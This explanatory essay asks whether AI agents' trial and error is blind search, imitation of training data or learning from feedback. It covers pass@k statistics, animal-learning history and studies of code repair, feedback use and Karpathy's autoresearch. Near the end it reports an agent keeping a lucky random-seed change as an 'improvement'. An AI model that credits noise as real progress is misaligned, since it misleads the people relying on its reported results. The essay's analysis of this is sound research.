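# Is trial and error by AI agents random search or goal-directed problem solving?

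## What would make trial and error blind, imitative or goal-directed?

Trial and error means solving a problem by making attempts, finding out which ones fail and continuing until one succeeds. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often work this way. A coding agent may write a dozen versions of a function before one passes the tests, and an agent in an unfamiliar game may spend most of its moves on actions that achieve nothing. The trajectory of such a run (the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and actions) shows how many attempts failed before one succeeded, but it does not establish what produced the failures.

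One explanation for an agent's success is blind search, in which the agent tries things without regard to the goal or to what earlier attempts revealed, and succeeds because it tries often enough. Another is imitation, in which it reproduces solutions, procedures or problem-solving habits from its training data, which includes many people's explanations of how they fixed a program or proved a theorem. The third is learning on the task, in which it uses what it learns from its failures to get closer to the goal. An agent may do all three in a single run, so these explanations are useful only if they are defined precisely enough to predict different results.

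### How an agent produces an attempt

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training and usually fixed afterwards. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Most actions use tools such as a file editor, a search engine or a command line. The model writes a tool call, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's next input as text. This repeats until the agent finishes or the budget runs out. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) describes a simple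 version in which the model generates candidates and separate validation programs accept or reject them.

The rule that gives the probability of each next action is the agent's policy. With $g$ for the goal and $h$ for the history of earlier attempts and their results, each attempt $a$ is a draw from

$$\pi(a \mid g, h).$$

The kind of search depends on whether the goal and past failures affect the probability of each possible attempt. In blind search, neither does. In prior-guided sampling, only the goal does, because the harness repeatedly gives a trained model the same task without adding earlier failures to the input. In feedback-driven search, both do, and attempts change according to what earlier ones revealed.

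Sampling from a trained model is random in that chance affects each draw, so the same prompt can yield different programs. But it is very different from random search over all possible programs. There are about 10^198 strings of 100 characters that can be typed on an ordinary keyboard, and hardly any of them would run. A trained model asked for a sorting function draws nearly all its samples from the tiny part of that space that looks like sorting functions. A random baseline is the result that a random procedure gets on the same task with the same budget. It means little unless the experimenter says whether the procedure draws from keystrokes, legal moves or samples from a model.

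### A lock with 1,000 codes

Suppose one of 1,000 codes, 000 to 999, opens a lock. An agent that guesses uniformly and may repeat itself has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each try and needs 1,000 tries on average. If it crosses off the codes it has tried, the average drops to (1 + 1,000)/2 = 500.5, because the right code is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. The search is still blind, because the agent could have shuffled the whole list beforehand and no failure would have changed the order of the remaining codes.

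Suppose the agent now has some experience of other locks, and so puts half its probability evenly on ten popular codes, one of which is right. Each popular code then has a probability of 0.05, so the average falls to 1/0.05 = 20 tries. This is a fiftyfold gain over uniform guessing with repeats, but the agent has learned nothing from failure, because it draws its nineteenth guess from the same distribution as its first.

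An agent can use feedback without knowing which codes are popular. If the lock signals whether each guess is too high or too low, an agent that always guesses the middle of the remaining range halves the options each time and needs at most 10 tries, because 2^10 is 1,024. An agent could also combine feedback with knowledge of popular codes. If one of the ten most popular codes is right, trying them one by one without repeats takes 5.5 tries on average, while using the high-or-low signal to search among them takes at most four.

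A prior can also slow the search. If the right code had been one of the 990 unpopular ones, the agent with the prior would have needed 1,980 tries on average, nearly twice as many as an agent that knew nothing about locks.

The standard measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$,

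$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With the helpful prior, $p$ is 0.05, so the chance of opening the lock is 40 per cent in ten tries and more than 99 per cent in a hundred. A success rate that rises with the number of attempts is therefore not evidence of learning.

In practice the experimenter does not know $p$. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a consistent underestimate. The remedy is to draw $n$ samples, count the number $c$ that pass, and work out what fraction of all possible sets of $k$ samples would contain at least one success:

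$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of 50 passing samples out of 200. For ten attempts, the simple formula gives 0.944 and the corrected one 0.948, a small difference that grows when successes are rare. Averaging over tasks can cause a larger error. If a model always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 0.5 however many attempts it gets, but the simple formula applied to that average predicts 0.999 for ten attempts.

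### When feedback makes the difference

A policy that beats uniform guessing is not blind, but showing that feedback helped requires a comparison with the same model, prior and number of attempts without feedback. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports such a comparison. A language model wrote lists of rules for acting in an environment and received a verifier's findings before the next round. In the control condition, the model restarted from the original prompt each time, under the same cap on rounds. The benefit of feedback varied with the task. On random grids, feedback raised verified coverage, the paper's measure of success, by about 14 percentage points over restarts, which barely improved on the model's first list. On other tasks, restarts closed most of the gap between the first list and the full method. The paper also cites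 earlier work on deterministic tasks in which fresh samples did as well as error messages at equal budgets.

Trial and error also varies with what the feedback contains. Ray and Goyal compared raw error messages with feedback that gave the location of the failure, the value found there and the admissible alternatives. Across 50 text-adventure games, with at most four model calls each, the fuller feedback raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and by 42 for Llama-3.1-8B. Feedback with only the location and value worked about as well as the raw messages, so most of the gain came from the list of alternatives. The agents used this information, but the validator had already eliminated many of the wrong options.

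A policy can also depend on the history without any learning. Harnesses usually keep a failed tool call in the transcript together with its error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this raised the probability of small language models repeating the failed call, over a fixed set of candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. The wording of the call accounted for 83 per cent of the effect, and replacing the verbatim call with a description of the failure removed 76 per cent of it. These models responded strongly to their history, but in the wrong direction, because the text of the failed call made them more likely to produce the same text again.

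Measuring whether behaviour changes after a failure is therefore not enough to rule out blind search. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, defines "adaptation" as the probability that the next action differs from the one that just failed. An agent guessing uniformly at random at the 1,000-code lock would score 0.999. The benchmark also measures the probability that the next step succeeds, calling this "tuning" when the agent retries the same tool with different inputs and "switching" when it changes tools. These scores still need to be compared with the success rate of fresh samples, because a new draw from a good prior will sometimes succeed too.

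### Where the behaviour comes from

The contrast between imitation and in-context learning concerns where an agent's behaviour comes from, which is a separate question from whether its attempts depend on feedback. Imitation draws on what training has already put into the model's weights. In-context learning occurs when a model improves at a task using information in its current input, with no change to its weights.

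An agent that halves the range of possible lock codes with every guess is doing feedback-driven search, though it may well be imitating a procedure from textbooks in its training data. It still has to learn in context that this lock's code lies above 500, just as a person who uses a method from school to find a fault in a new machine still has to learn where the fault is. Evidence that an agent copied its method therefore does not show that it learned nothing on the task.

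Trial-and-error habits can also come from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. This process is itself trial and error, but it happens before the agent starts its current task. A habit of testing one change at a time could come from human text, reinforcement learning or both, and the trajectory of a single run will look the same in each case.

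Withholding the results of an agent's trials while keeping the task the same can separate what it already knew from what it learns during the task. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) does this for CRISPR screens, experiments in which biologists disable genes to find those that affect some trait. Language models chose which genes to test over several rounds, with or without being told which earlier tests were hits. Every language model tested did worse without this feedback, so all of them had been learning from the results to some degree. But the gain from feedback was limited, and the language models' strength on this task lay mainly in what they already knew. AssayFormer, the paper's own model, performed rather poorly without feedback and gained much more from it. A hybrid that used a language model for the early rounds and AssayFormer for the later ones did well both with and without feedback.

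Wainrib and colleagues also note that an earlier study found several language-model agents largely insensitive to experimental feedback, whereas they found that sufficiently capable models benefit from it substantially. A general conclusion about language models would have hidden this difference.

### An older debate about cats, apes and rats

Psychologists argued over the same alternatives long before language models. In 1897 and 1898 the American psychologist Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door by clawing a loop, pulling a string or turning a button. Most of the cats squeezed, bit and clawed at everything until some movement happened to release them. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped out, and Thorndike said the pleasure that followed "stamped in" the successful one. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial and 7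 seconds on its twenty-fourth.

Thorndike's cats were more likely to try some movements than others from the start. He held that a cat's first movements in a new box came from general impulses, mostly inherited, and did not depend on the features of that box. A cat that had escaped from one box by clawing also clawed more in the next. In policy terms, heredity and earlier boxes supplied the prior, and success changed it slowly from trial to trial, much as reinforcement learning changes a model's weights.

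In *The Mentality of Apes*, Kohler (1925) objected that the boxes hid most of their mechanism, so the cats had no chance to show understanding. In his own experiments, the animal could see the whole problem or already knew the area. When he threw a banana out of a window and closed the shutter, the chimpanzee Sultan ran at once through the door, along the corridor and round to the spot outside. Kohler counted a solution as insight if it was complete, appeared as one continuous action and fitted the layout of the situation. Hens behind a fence, by contrast, ran back and forth until they happened to reach a favourable place, and only then did some of them run straight round to the food.

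Köhler allowed that apes could stumble on solutions. When his chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach fruit, they understood the general idea of putting another box on top, but they got the boxes to stay up largely by muddling. A single performance could therefore combine a directed plan with haphazard execution.

A smooth solution has other possible explanations, though. Gould and Gould, in *The Animal Mind*, point out that the chimpanzees knew their surroundings, unlike the dogs and cats of earlier tests, and that a dog familiar with the room also solved the window problem. They describe the chimpanzees' pauses before acting as a kind of trial and error in thought, which someone watching only their movements would miss. Someone watching only an AI agent's actions would likewise miss the plans it considered and rejected in its written reasoning.

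Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, gave further reason to doubt Kohler's criterion. He trained a pigeon to peck a toy banana, climb onto a box, open a door and push a box towards targets. When he placed the banana out of reach and the box behind the door, the bird quickly combined the four trained skills into a new solution that looked human. An AI agent that solves a new problem in one fluent sequence may likewise be combining pieces of its training data, and an observer who doesn't know that data can hardly tell.

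Rats' errors turned out to be less random than they looked. In *Hypothesis versus chance in the pre-solution period in sensory discrimination-learning*, Krechevsky argued that a rat that has not yet learned which cue matters tries one solution after another, giving each up when it fails. He called these systematic responses "hypotheses". For example, a rat might keep to one side before it ever responds to a light.

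Systematic trials do not guarantee progress, however. In a later experiment, Krechevsky (1933) ran rats for 14 days in a maze with no solution, where any systematic response led into an open alley half the time and a dead end the other half. The rats could form eight different hypotheses, but they could not learn from the results which was best.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests language-model agents in unfamiliar games. In one game the agent serves dishes at banquets, and each dish is either acceptable or not. In three of its first five episodes, an agent running GPT-5 Mini served whichever dish was listed first on the menu at all three banquets. It recorded this policy in its notes, although dishes in that position sometimes failed. An agent running Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, worked out that sourness was irrelevant, then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness. Both agents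 were systematic, but only the Kimi K3 agent used its results to choose its next test. These are single runs, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a general theory of trial and error, in which creative thought requires blind variation and selective retention. People produce ideas without knowing which will work, and keep those that do. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the long dispute over the theory may persist because neither side defined its terms. He describes an idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness and any prior knowledge of that usefulness. Under these definitions, ideas can be blind without being equally probable. A cat that claws first has a strong preference for clawing, but not because it knows anything about the latch. By the same reasoning,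 a language model's preference for one kind of program counts as knowledge only so far as it tracks what works on the task.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described problem solving as search. In the simplest form, generate-and-test, a program produces a candidate, checks it and produces another if it fails. To solve 7x + 3 = 2x + 18, it would try numbers until one fits. A program using means-ends analysis instead compares the present state with the goal and picks a step that reduces the difference. It subtracts 2x from both sides, then 3, then divides by 5 and arrives at x = 3 without a failed attempt. Goal-directed problem solving may therefore involve little trial and error, and a long run of failures usually means that the agent lacks knowledge that would have shortened the search.

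Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, treats means-ends analysis as a general description of human thought, but adds that it needs a concept of strength to explain why people improve with practice. His theory supplies this through rules that play a role similar to the stimulus-response bonds of older theories. The same theory can therefore include both goal direction and gradual strengthening by success.

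### What each explanation predicts

The same sequence of failures can fit several explanations of an agent's behaviour, so experimenters have to change the task to tell them apart. They can remove the feedback or scramble it so that it no longer matches the attempts. They can change the goal but keep the environment the same. This change is also relevant to goal-directedness, the degree to which an agent's behaviour is explained by its using its capabilities to reach a goal. Goal-directedness has its own formal measures. Experimenters can also make the environment unfamiliar or allow more attempts. Some of these changes are simpler to make in bandit tasks, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

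Imitation has two rows in the table because copying solutions and copying a procedure lead to different predictions. The predictions are for pure cases, and results for an agent that combines these cases should fall in between.

| Explanation | Feedback removed or scrambled | Goal changed | Environment unfamiliar | Budget grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | No change | The same attempts continue; success depends on how many options meet the new goal | No change, if the number of options and the share that succeed stay the same | Success rises at the rate of the random baseline |
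| Imitation of solutions (prior-guided sampling) | No change | Attempts change at once if training covered the new goal; otherwise familiar answers persist | Success falls, sometimes below the random baseline | Success on each task follows 1 − (1 − p)^k and stays near zero where p is tiny |
| Imitation of a procedure | The usual steps continue; results suffer where the steps rely on feedback | The routine persists even where it no longer serves the goal | Success falls where the routine does not fit | Success levels off once the routine has run its course |
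| Learning on the task (feedback-driven search) | Results fall to the level of independent attempts; scrambled feedback can push them lower | Attempts change, and facts already learned about the environment carry over | Early attempts do poorly and later ones improve | Later attempts succeed more often than earlier ones while there is still something to learn |

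## Do agents learn from failed attempts or simply draw again?

An experimenter can test whether an agent learns from its failures by comparing $k$ independent attempts with $k$ successive attempts in which the same agent sees its earlier results, using the same total compute for each set.

Computation is harder to match than the number of attempts. A revision usually takes more computation than a fresh draw, because the model has to read its earlier attempts and often writes a diagnosis before trying again. Some experimenters therefore count money or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) instead of attempts. Revisions and independent attempts also need the same checker. If the agent can stop revising as soon as an attempt passes the tests, but a single answer must be chosen from the independent attempts without tests, revision can score higher even if the agent learns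 nothing.

### Why success falls after failure

An agent's success rate can fall over a long series of attempts even while the agent is learning, because the easy tasks are solved first and leave the series. The trend in that rate is therefore not a reliable test of learning.

Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of solving each of 100 easy tasks and a 0.01 chance of solving each of 100 hard ones, and draws afresh every time. Its first attempts succeed 25.5 per cent of the time. They leave about 50 easy tasks and 99 hard ones, so its second attempts succeed at a rate of

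$$\frac{50 \times 0.5 + 99 \times 0.01}{149} = 17.4 \text{ per cent}.$$

After five failures, 97 per cent of the remaining tasks are hard, so the success rate is down to 2.6 per cent even though the agent has not changed.

The same thing happens with any mixture of tasks. If the chance of success has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across tasks, a fresh attempt after one failure succeeds with probability

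$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu},$$

which is lower than $\mu$ whenever the tasks differ in difficulty at all.

Now suppose the agent does learn, and a failure raises its chance of success on the next attempt by a fifth, to 0.6 on easy tasks and 0.012 on hard ones. Its second attempts then succeed 20.9 per cent of the time. That is below the 25.5 per cent for first attempts, but the relevant comparison is with the 17.4 per cent that fresh draws achieve on the same failed tasks.

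Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a similar problem in claims about single runs. Several analysts had plotted agents' success against the time humans need for each task, and concluded that an agent's risk of failing declines as a task goes on. Zhao proved that many such curves could equally arise if the risk were constant within each task but differed between tasks. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. In data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Zhao found no clear evidence of a declining risk for any model, though the analysis rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

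Agents' failures do cluster on particular tasks. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, tested six systems in three runs each, and 64.8 per cent of failures were on targets that the same system failed all three times. If all targets were equally hard, a system that completed 36 per cent of them, as two of the six did, would have only about 41 per cent of its failures on targets it failed every time. The comparison is rough, because the 64.8 per cent covers all six systems. When one system failed a target every time, the others did not necessarily fail it too, so difficulty depends partly on the agent.

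### How far fresh draws can go

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured what a model can do by repeated sampling alone. One benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues in which a project's own tests check each solution. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. Within each attempt, the agent could respond to what its tools returned, but no information passed from one attempt to the next.

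These results also show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If every issue had the same 15.9 per cent chance of success, 17 attempts would have solved about 95 per cent of them. The model solved far fewer even after 250 attempts because it hardly ever succeeded on some issues. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one sample and 7.1 per cent with 10,000, while the Pythia models solved none even with 10,000. These results do not show whether further training widens the range of problems a model can solve or only makes its rare successes more common.

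Repeated sampling is a demanding baseline for any method said to learn from failure, because it can be cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while a single attempt per issue with GPT-4o, using the same agent software, solved 24 per cent for $39. Systems that evolve programs over many generations need a similar baseline, with random variation in place of their search method.

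Repeated sampling also depends on a reliable checker. With 100 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. With 10,000, it did so for 98.4 per cent. When majority voting or a trained scoring model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. The model found more correct answers, but these methods could not pick them out.

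### Repairing code on the same budget

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared revision with fresh draws. A model wrote several programs, and software ran them against tests. If all of them failed, the model received each program with its error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repaired version. For the control, the same model wrote the same total number of programs from scratch. The overall trends were the same when the comparison was based on the number of tokens instead of programs.

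The advantage of repair was small and depended on how the model divided its attempts between new programs and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with repair as with fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but only 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each. For GPT-3.5 on the same set, the gains from repair were marginal overall but reached 34 per cent on competition-level problems. Both repair and resampling worked better on easier tasks, which made it hard to predict which method would do better.

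Starting with more programs consistently helped, while adding more repairs to the same few programs usually did not. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger first set is more likely to contain a program close enough to correct to be worth repairing. An agent that keeps working on its first idea may do worse than one that starts over, even if it reads every error message.

Better explanations made repair much more effective. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's errors, GPT-3.5 beat both fresh sampling and its own unaided repair at every budget. When human programmers explained GPT-4's errors, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent. These models could act on a good diagnosis but were poor at producing one. They are now old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current agents.

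### Withheld feedback and placebo reasoning

A model can revise a response successfully without using the feedback, because it may notice the error on a second look or happen to write something better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports an experiment in which models revised flawed responses with or without a user's comment on what was wrong. In 2,000 synthetic cases, the larger model resolved the issue 95.6 per cent of the time with the comment and 86.3 per cent without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 77.9 and 42.7 per cent. The comment helped both models, but the larger one would have fixed most of the flaws anyway, so its 95.6 per cent success rate alone would greatly overstate how much it learned from the user.

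The written reasoning in an agent's trajectory is also weak evidence of learning, though it often reads like a person working out what to do after a setback, and it is natural to credit it for the agent's success. Many harnesses follow *ReAct* (2022), a method in which a model alternates between writing thoughts and taking actions. Its prompt contains solved examples with thoughts such as a plan for where to look next.

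Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* by replacing the thoughts in the examples with a placebo: "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." They tested mainly on AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks. In another condition, they kept the real thoughts but took both examples from a different kind of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

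| Model | Original examples | Placebo thoughts | Examples from another kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4, older version | 23.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4, newer version | 26.7 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 30 | 6.6 |

The placebo did as well as real reasoning, or better, for three of the five models, but worse for GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus. Claude Opus completed 16 fewer of the 60 tasks, which cut its success rate almost in half. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence on performance, which is too strong for these two models. They were also the only models that had done better with ReAct than with examples that contained no thoughts. The content of the thoughts seems to have mattered mainly where having thoughts was useful.

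Changing the example tasks had a much larger effect. Every model failed almost completely when neither example matched its task, even though tasks such as heating an object and putting one somewhere require many of the same actions. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were retrieving and adapting the examples in the prompt. That would be imitation in the ordinary sense, though of the prompt rather than the training data.

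The game gave real replies in all these conditions, so the experiment does not show that agents ignore feedback. Another variation suggests that they can use it, or at least copy its use. When the examples included invalid moves that produced the reply "Nothing happens", the newer GPT-4's score rose from 26.7 to 60 per cent. It scored 70 per cent when the examples contained no thoughts.

### When correct feedback is not enough

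Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how much models can improve at most when given feedback. After each wrong answer from the model under test, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it had been given along with a full solution where one existed. The tested model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the explanations in its input, for up to ten rounds. The study covered three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine sets of questions.

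Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 per cent below the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 per cent. On four of the question sets, a separate model, o4-mini, classified the errors Claude still made after ten rounds. Between 63 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the set and the version of Claude, were failures to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of o4-mini's classifications.

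The models did use the feedback, though. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3 per cent on AIME with detailed explanations and 46.6 per cent when it was told only "The answer is wrong!" after each wrong answer. Both conditions allowed the same number of attempts, so the difference came from the content of the explanations.

With the bare message, the same model reached about 86 per cent on GPQA, which is worse than random guessing would do. GPQA questions normally have four possible answers, so ten uniform random guesses would include the right one 94 per cent of the time, and an agent that crossed off each rejected answer would need at most four guesses. Jiang and colleagues saw models keep returning to one or two options on multiple-choice questions after being told those options were wrong.

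Preventing the models from repeating answers helped. In one variation, the experimenters drew 25 answers in each round, removed any that the model had already given and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy well above what more random sampling achieved alone, but not to the level of the ideal model. Repetition was therefore part of the problem, and a few lines of software can prevent it. The rest of the shortfall is harder to explain, because neither the models' confidence in their first answers nor the popularity of the subject predicted it, and different models got stuck on different questions.

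The study shows that models do not make full use of correct feedback. It had no control in which the models answered ten times from the original prompt alone, so it cannot show how much of their improvement came from the extra attempts.

### Learning from rewards alone

Other experiments remove the explanations and give the model only a reward, a signal of how good its answer was. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, had models sort short texts into categories. In one task, the model read a bank customer's query, chose one of 77 labels and found out only whether that label was right. The query, the model's label and the result then went into its context for later queries. Because each query was new, the model could not succeed by ruling out wrong labels.

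Qwen2.5-7B started at 6.2 per cent accuracy on this task and reached 72.2 per cent with no change to its weights. Almost all the gain disappeared when the experimenters removed the rewards or inverted them, marking correct answers wrong and wrong ones correct. The model still saw many bank queries in those conditions, so exposure to them alone cannot explain the improvement. Accuracy also rose, though less, when the experimenters replaced labels such as "calendar update" with meaningless strings such as "label_5". Training could not have taught the model what "label_5" stood for, so it must have learned this in context.

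But the model was learning almost entirely from its successes. The basic method did not learn effectively when the context included wrong answers as well as right ones, but it worked very well when the software kept only the right ones. A correct answer is more informative here because it identifies the label, while a wrong answer rules out only one of 77 labels. That does not explain why adding wrong answers made the results worse, since an ideal learner could have ignored them. A variation that showed the model a random selection of past results worked better than the basic method when wrong answers were included, but it still did best without them.

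This qualifies the evidence for learning on the task. The model improved because of feedback, but the harness did much of the selection by discarding failures. Monea and colleagues conclude that the models are inherently weak at learning implicitly from mistakes. Their experiments used fairly small models that gave a label without first writing out any reasoning.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the usual meaning of trial and error, because its models tried the same problem repeatedly. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. Before each new attempt, it was given all its earlier ones, with a score from 0 to 3 after every step. GPT-4.1 also produced these scores, using a different prompt, by rating how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

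GPT-4.1 solved 90 per cent of the problems when it could see its earlier attempts and their scores, and was told alternately to try something different and to build on the best attempts so far. With fifty independent attempts, it solved 49 per cent, even with a perfect checker to pick out the best one. It solved 47 per cent with Self-Refine and 44 per cent with Reflexion, two methods in which the model writes criticisms of its own work. Numerical scores thus helped the model more than its own written criticism did.

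The controls make it unlikely that this was only a wider search. Performance dropped when the experimenters set every score to zero, when they kept only the last three attempts in the context, and when they removed the scores and asked only for an answer unlike the earlier ones. An agent that gained only by avoiding repetition should have done just as well in the last condition.

In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself, so they added no outside information. The result suggests that it could judge partial solutions better than it could find complete ones, and that it could use those judgements when they were in its context. In another test, models wrote abstracts for research papers published after their training ended. Their only feedback was a score for overlap with the real abstract, which did add outside information. Independent sampling and Reflexion soon stopped improving,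 while attempts with the scores in context kept improving over 200 rounds. Memory of the abstracts cannot explain this improvement, although the models may have found matching words without learning anything about the research.

Fifty attempts that include a growing history of earlier ones cost more than fifty fresh attempts, so Song and colleagues also compared the methods by dollar cost on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. The method with rewards still performed better. Its advantage was less clear for a model trained to reason at length before answering. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the method solved 80 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 83 per cent for Self-Refine, and tied with Reflexion on another mathematics competition.

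The two studies differ on how useful failures are, but their models also received different feedback. A score after each step can show where a failed attempt went wrong, while "incorrect" after one of 77 labels rules out only that label. GPT-4.1 was also much larger than most of the models in the earlier study, and it wrote out its steps. An experiment would need to vary these differences one at a time to show which matters most.

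### Fewer repeated failures in newer agents

Early evidence suggests that agents' responses to failure were changing between model generations. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR staff read 31 failed runs by an agent using a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by an agent using OpenAI's later reasoning model o1, and assigned each run one main cause of failure. More than a third of the GPT-4 runs failed because the agent repeated actions that made no progress, such as rerunning a command that always produced the same error. Only 2 of the o1 runs failed this way.

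The harnesses differed as well as the models. METR ran o1 in one that generated six possible commands at each step and chose the one with the best score. It generated three of the six without regard to the current plan, to make the options more varied. Such a harness could break a loop even if the model had learned nothing from its errors. But METR also saw better recovery from mistakes in GPT-4o, which ran in the same harness as GPT-4, so the change of harness probably does not account for the whole improvement.

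Half of the o1 agent's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. METR notes that o1 may have been failing on harder tasks, so differences in task difficulty may again be skewing the comparison.

Reasoning before acting may have contributed to the change. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which reviews research on autonomous systems, describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models without a thinking mode. With thinking on, Qwen3's accuracy was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn. Gumaan found that a failed tool call in the transcript made small models more likely to repeat it, but this effect may be much weaker in models that reason first.

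Reports on newer agents differ on how common loops still are. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, attributes poor results on long tasks mainly to agents losing track of the objective and getting stuck in unproductive loops. That fits METR's GPT-4 runs much better than its o1 runs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface rather than coding agents, reports different problems. These agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, but they lost track of constraints in the instructions, acted on screens that had since changed and overlooked information that came up during the task. An agent can make these mistakes without repeating an action, so one that rarely repeats failures may still miss much of what its attempts reveal.

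## Do agents that run experiments beat random search and standard optimisers?

An agent that runs experiments can choose what to try next using what it has read and the results so far. Random search uses neither, and standard optimisers use only the results. An agent that used both sources well should therefore beat random search and standard optimisers. Most of the comparisons come from machine learning, where agents adjust how other models train. Many of the adjustments are to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone has to choose before training starts.

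### Autoresearch and the dispute over it

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, published autoresearch, a project in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits a single file containing the model's design, settings and training loop. The edited code trains the model for five minutes, then a program that the agent may not change measures how well the model predicts unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it if not, then tries another. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied them to a larger model, its training time fell by 11 per cent.

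Critics objected that this was AutoML, the automatic choice of models and settings, which laboratories have used for years. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one user asked whether the model was "more or less making random changes which sometimes work", and how a standard optimiser would do with the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy replied that the agent can rewrite any of the code and needs no human to step in. It also runs its experiments in sequence, so it can home in on a good value by repeated halving, as in the lock example, instead of testing a whole grid of values. He told other critics that it was "learning from previous experiments".

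But he conceded that many of the changes the agent made without special prompting looked like adjustments to existing settings, and that models seemed reluctant to pursue open-ended research. Another user noticed that the last improvement on Karpathy's chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed only determines which random numbers the training code draws, so the agent had kept a lucky result. Any loop that keeps the best score from a single noisy run will sometimes keep a lucky one, however well it chooses its experiments.

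The argument resumed in a second Hacker News discussion, *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026). Karpathy said he had since told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and that it had come back with new architectural components, some of which helped. These were new code, not just new settings, though the agent took the ideas from other people's work. A critic answered that Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of past results to choose the next trial, would have found most of the actual changes much faster. Neither cited a measured comparison.

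SkyPilot, which makes software for managing jobs on cloud computers, gave the coding agent Claude Code 16 GPUs, the processors that train neural networks, and let it run about 910 experiments in eight hours. The score improved from 1.003 to 0.974 (lower is better). Ordinary tuning in the first 200 experiments produced 0.022 of that 0.029 gain. The agent then found that a wider model did better, which improved the score by 0.004 according to SkyPilot's figures, although SkyPilot describes this as the biggest single jump. The width is also a number in the file, like the settings tuned earlier.

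One episode in this run does look like learning on the task. The agent noticed that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on the faster of its two types of GPU, which completed more training in five minutes. It then began to screen ideas on the slower chips and confirm the best ones on the faster chips. Screening ideas with less compute first is common practice, and the model had probably read about it, but it learned from its own results that the hardware was affecting the scores. The same effect weakens SkyPilot's account of the later gains, because the best score improved by only 0.003 after experiment 420, and some of that may have come from the move to faster chips.

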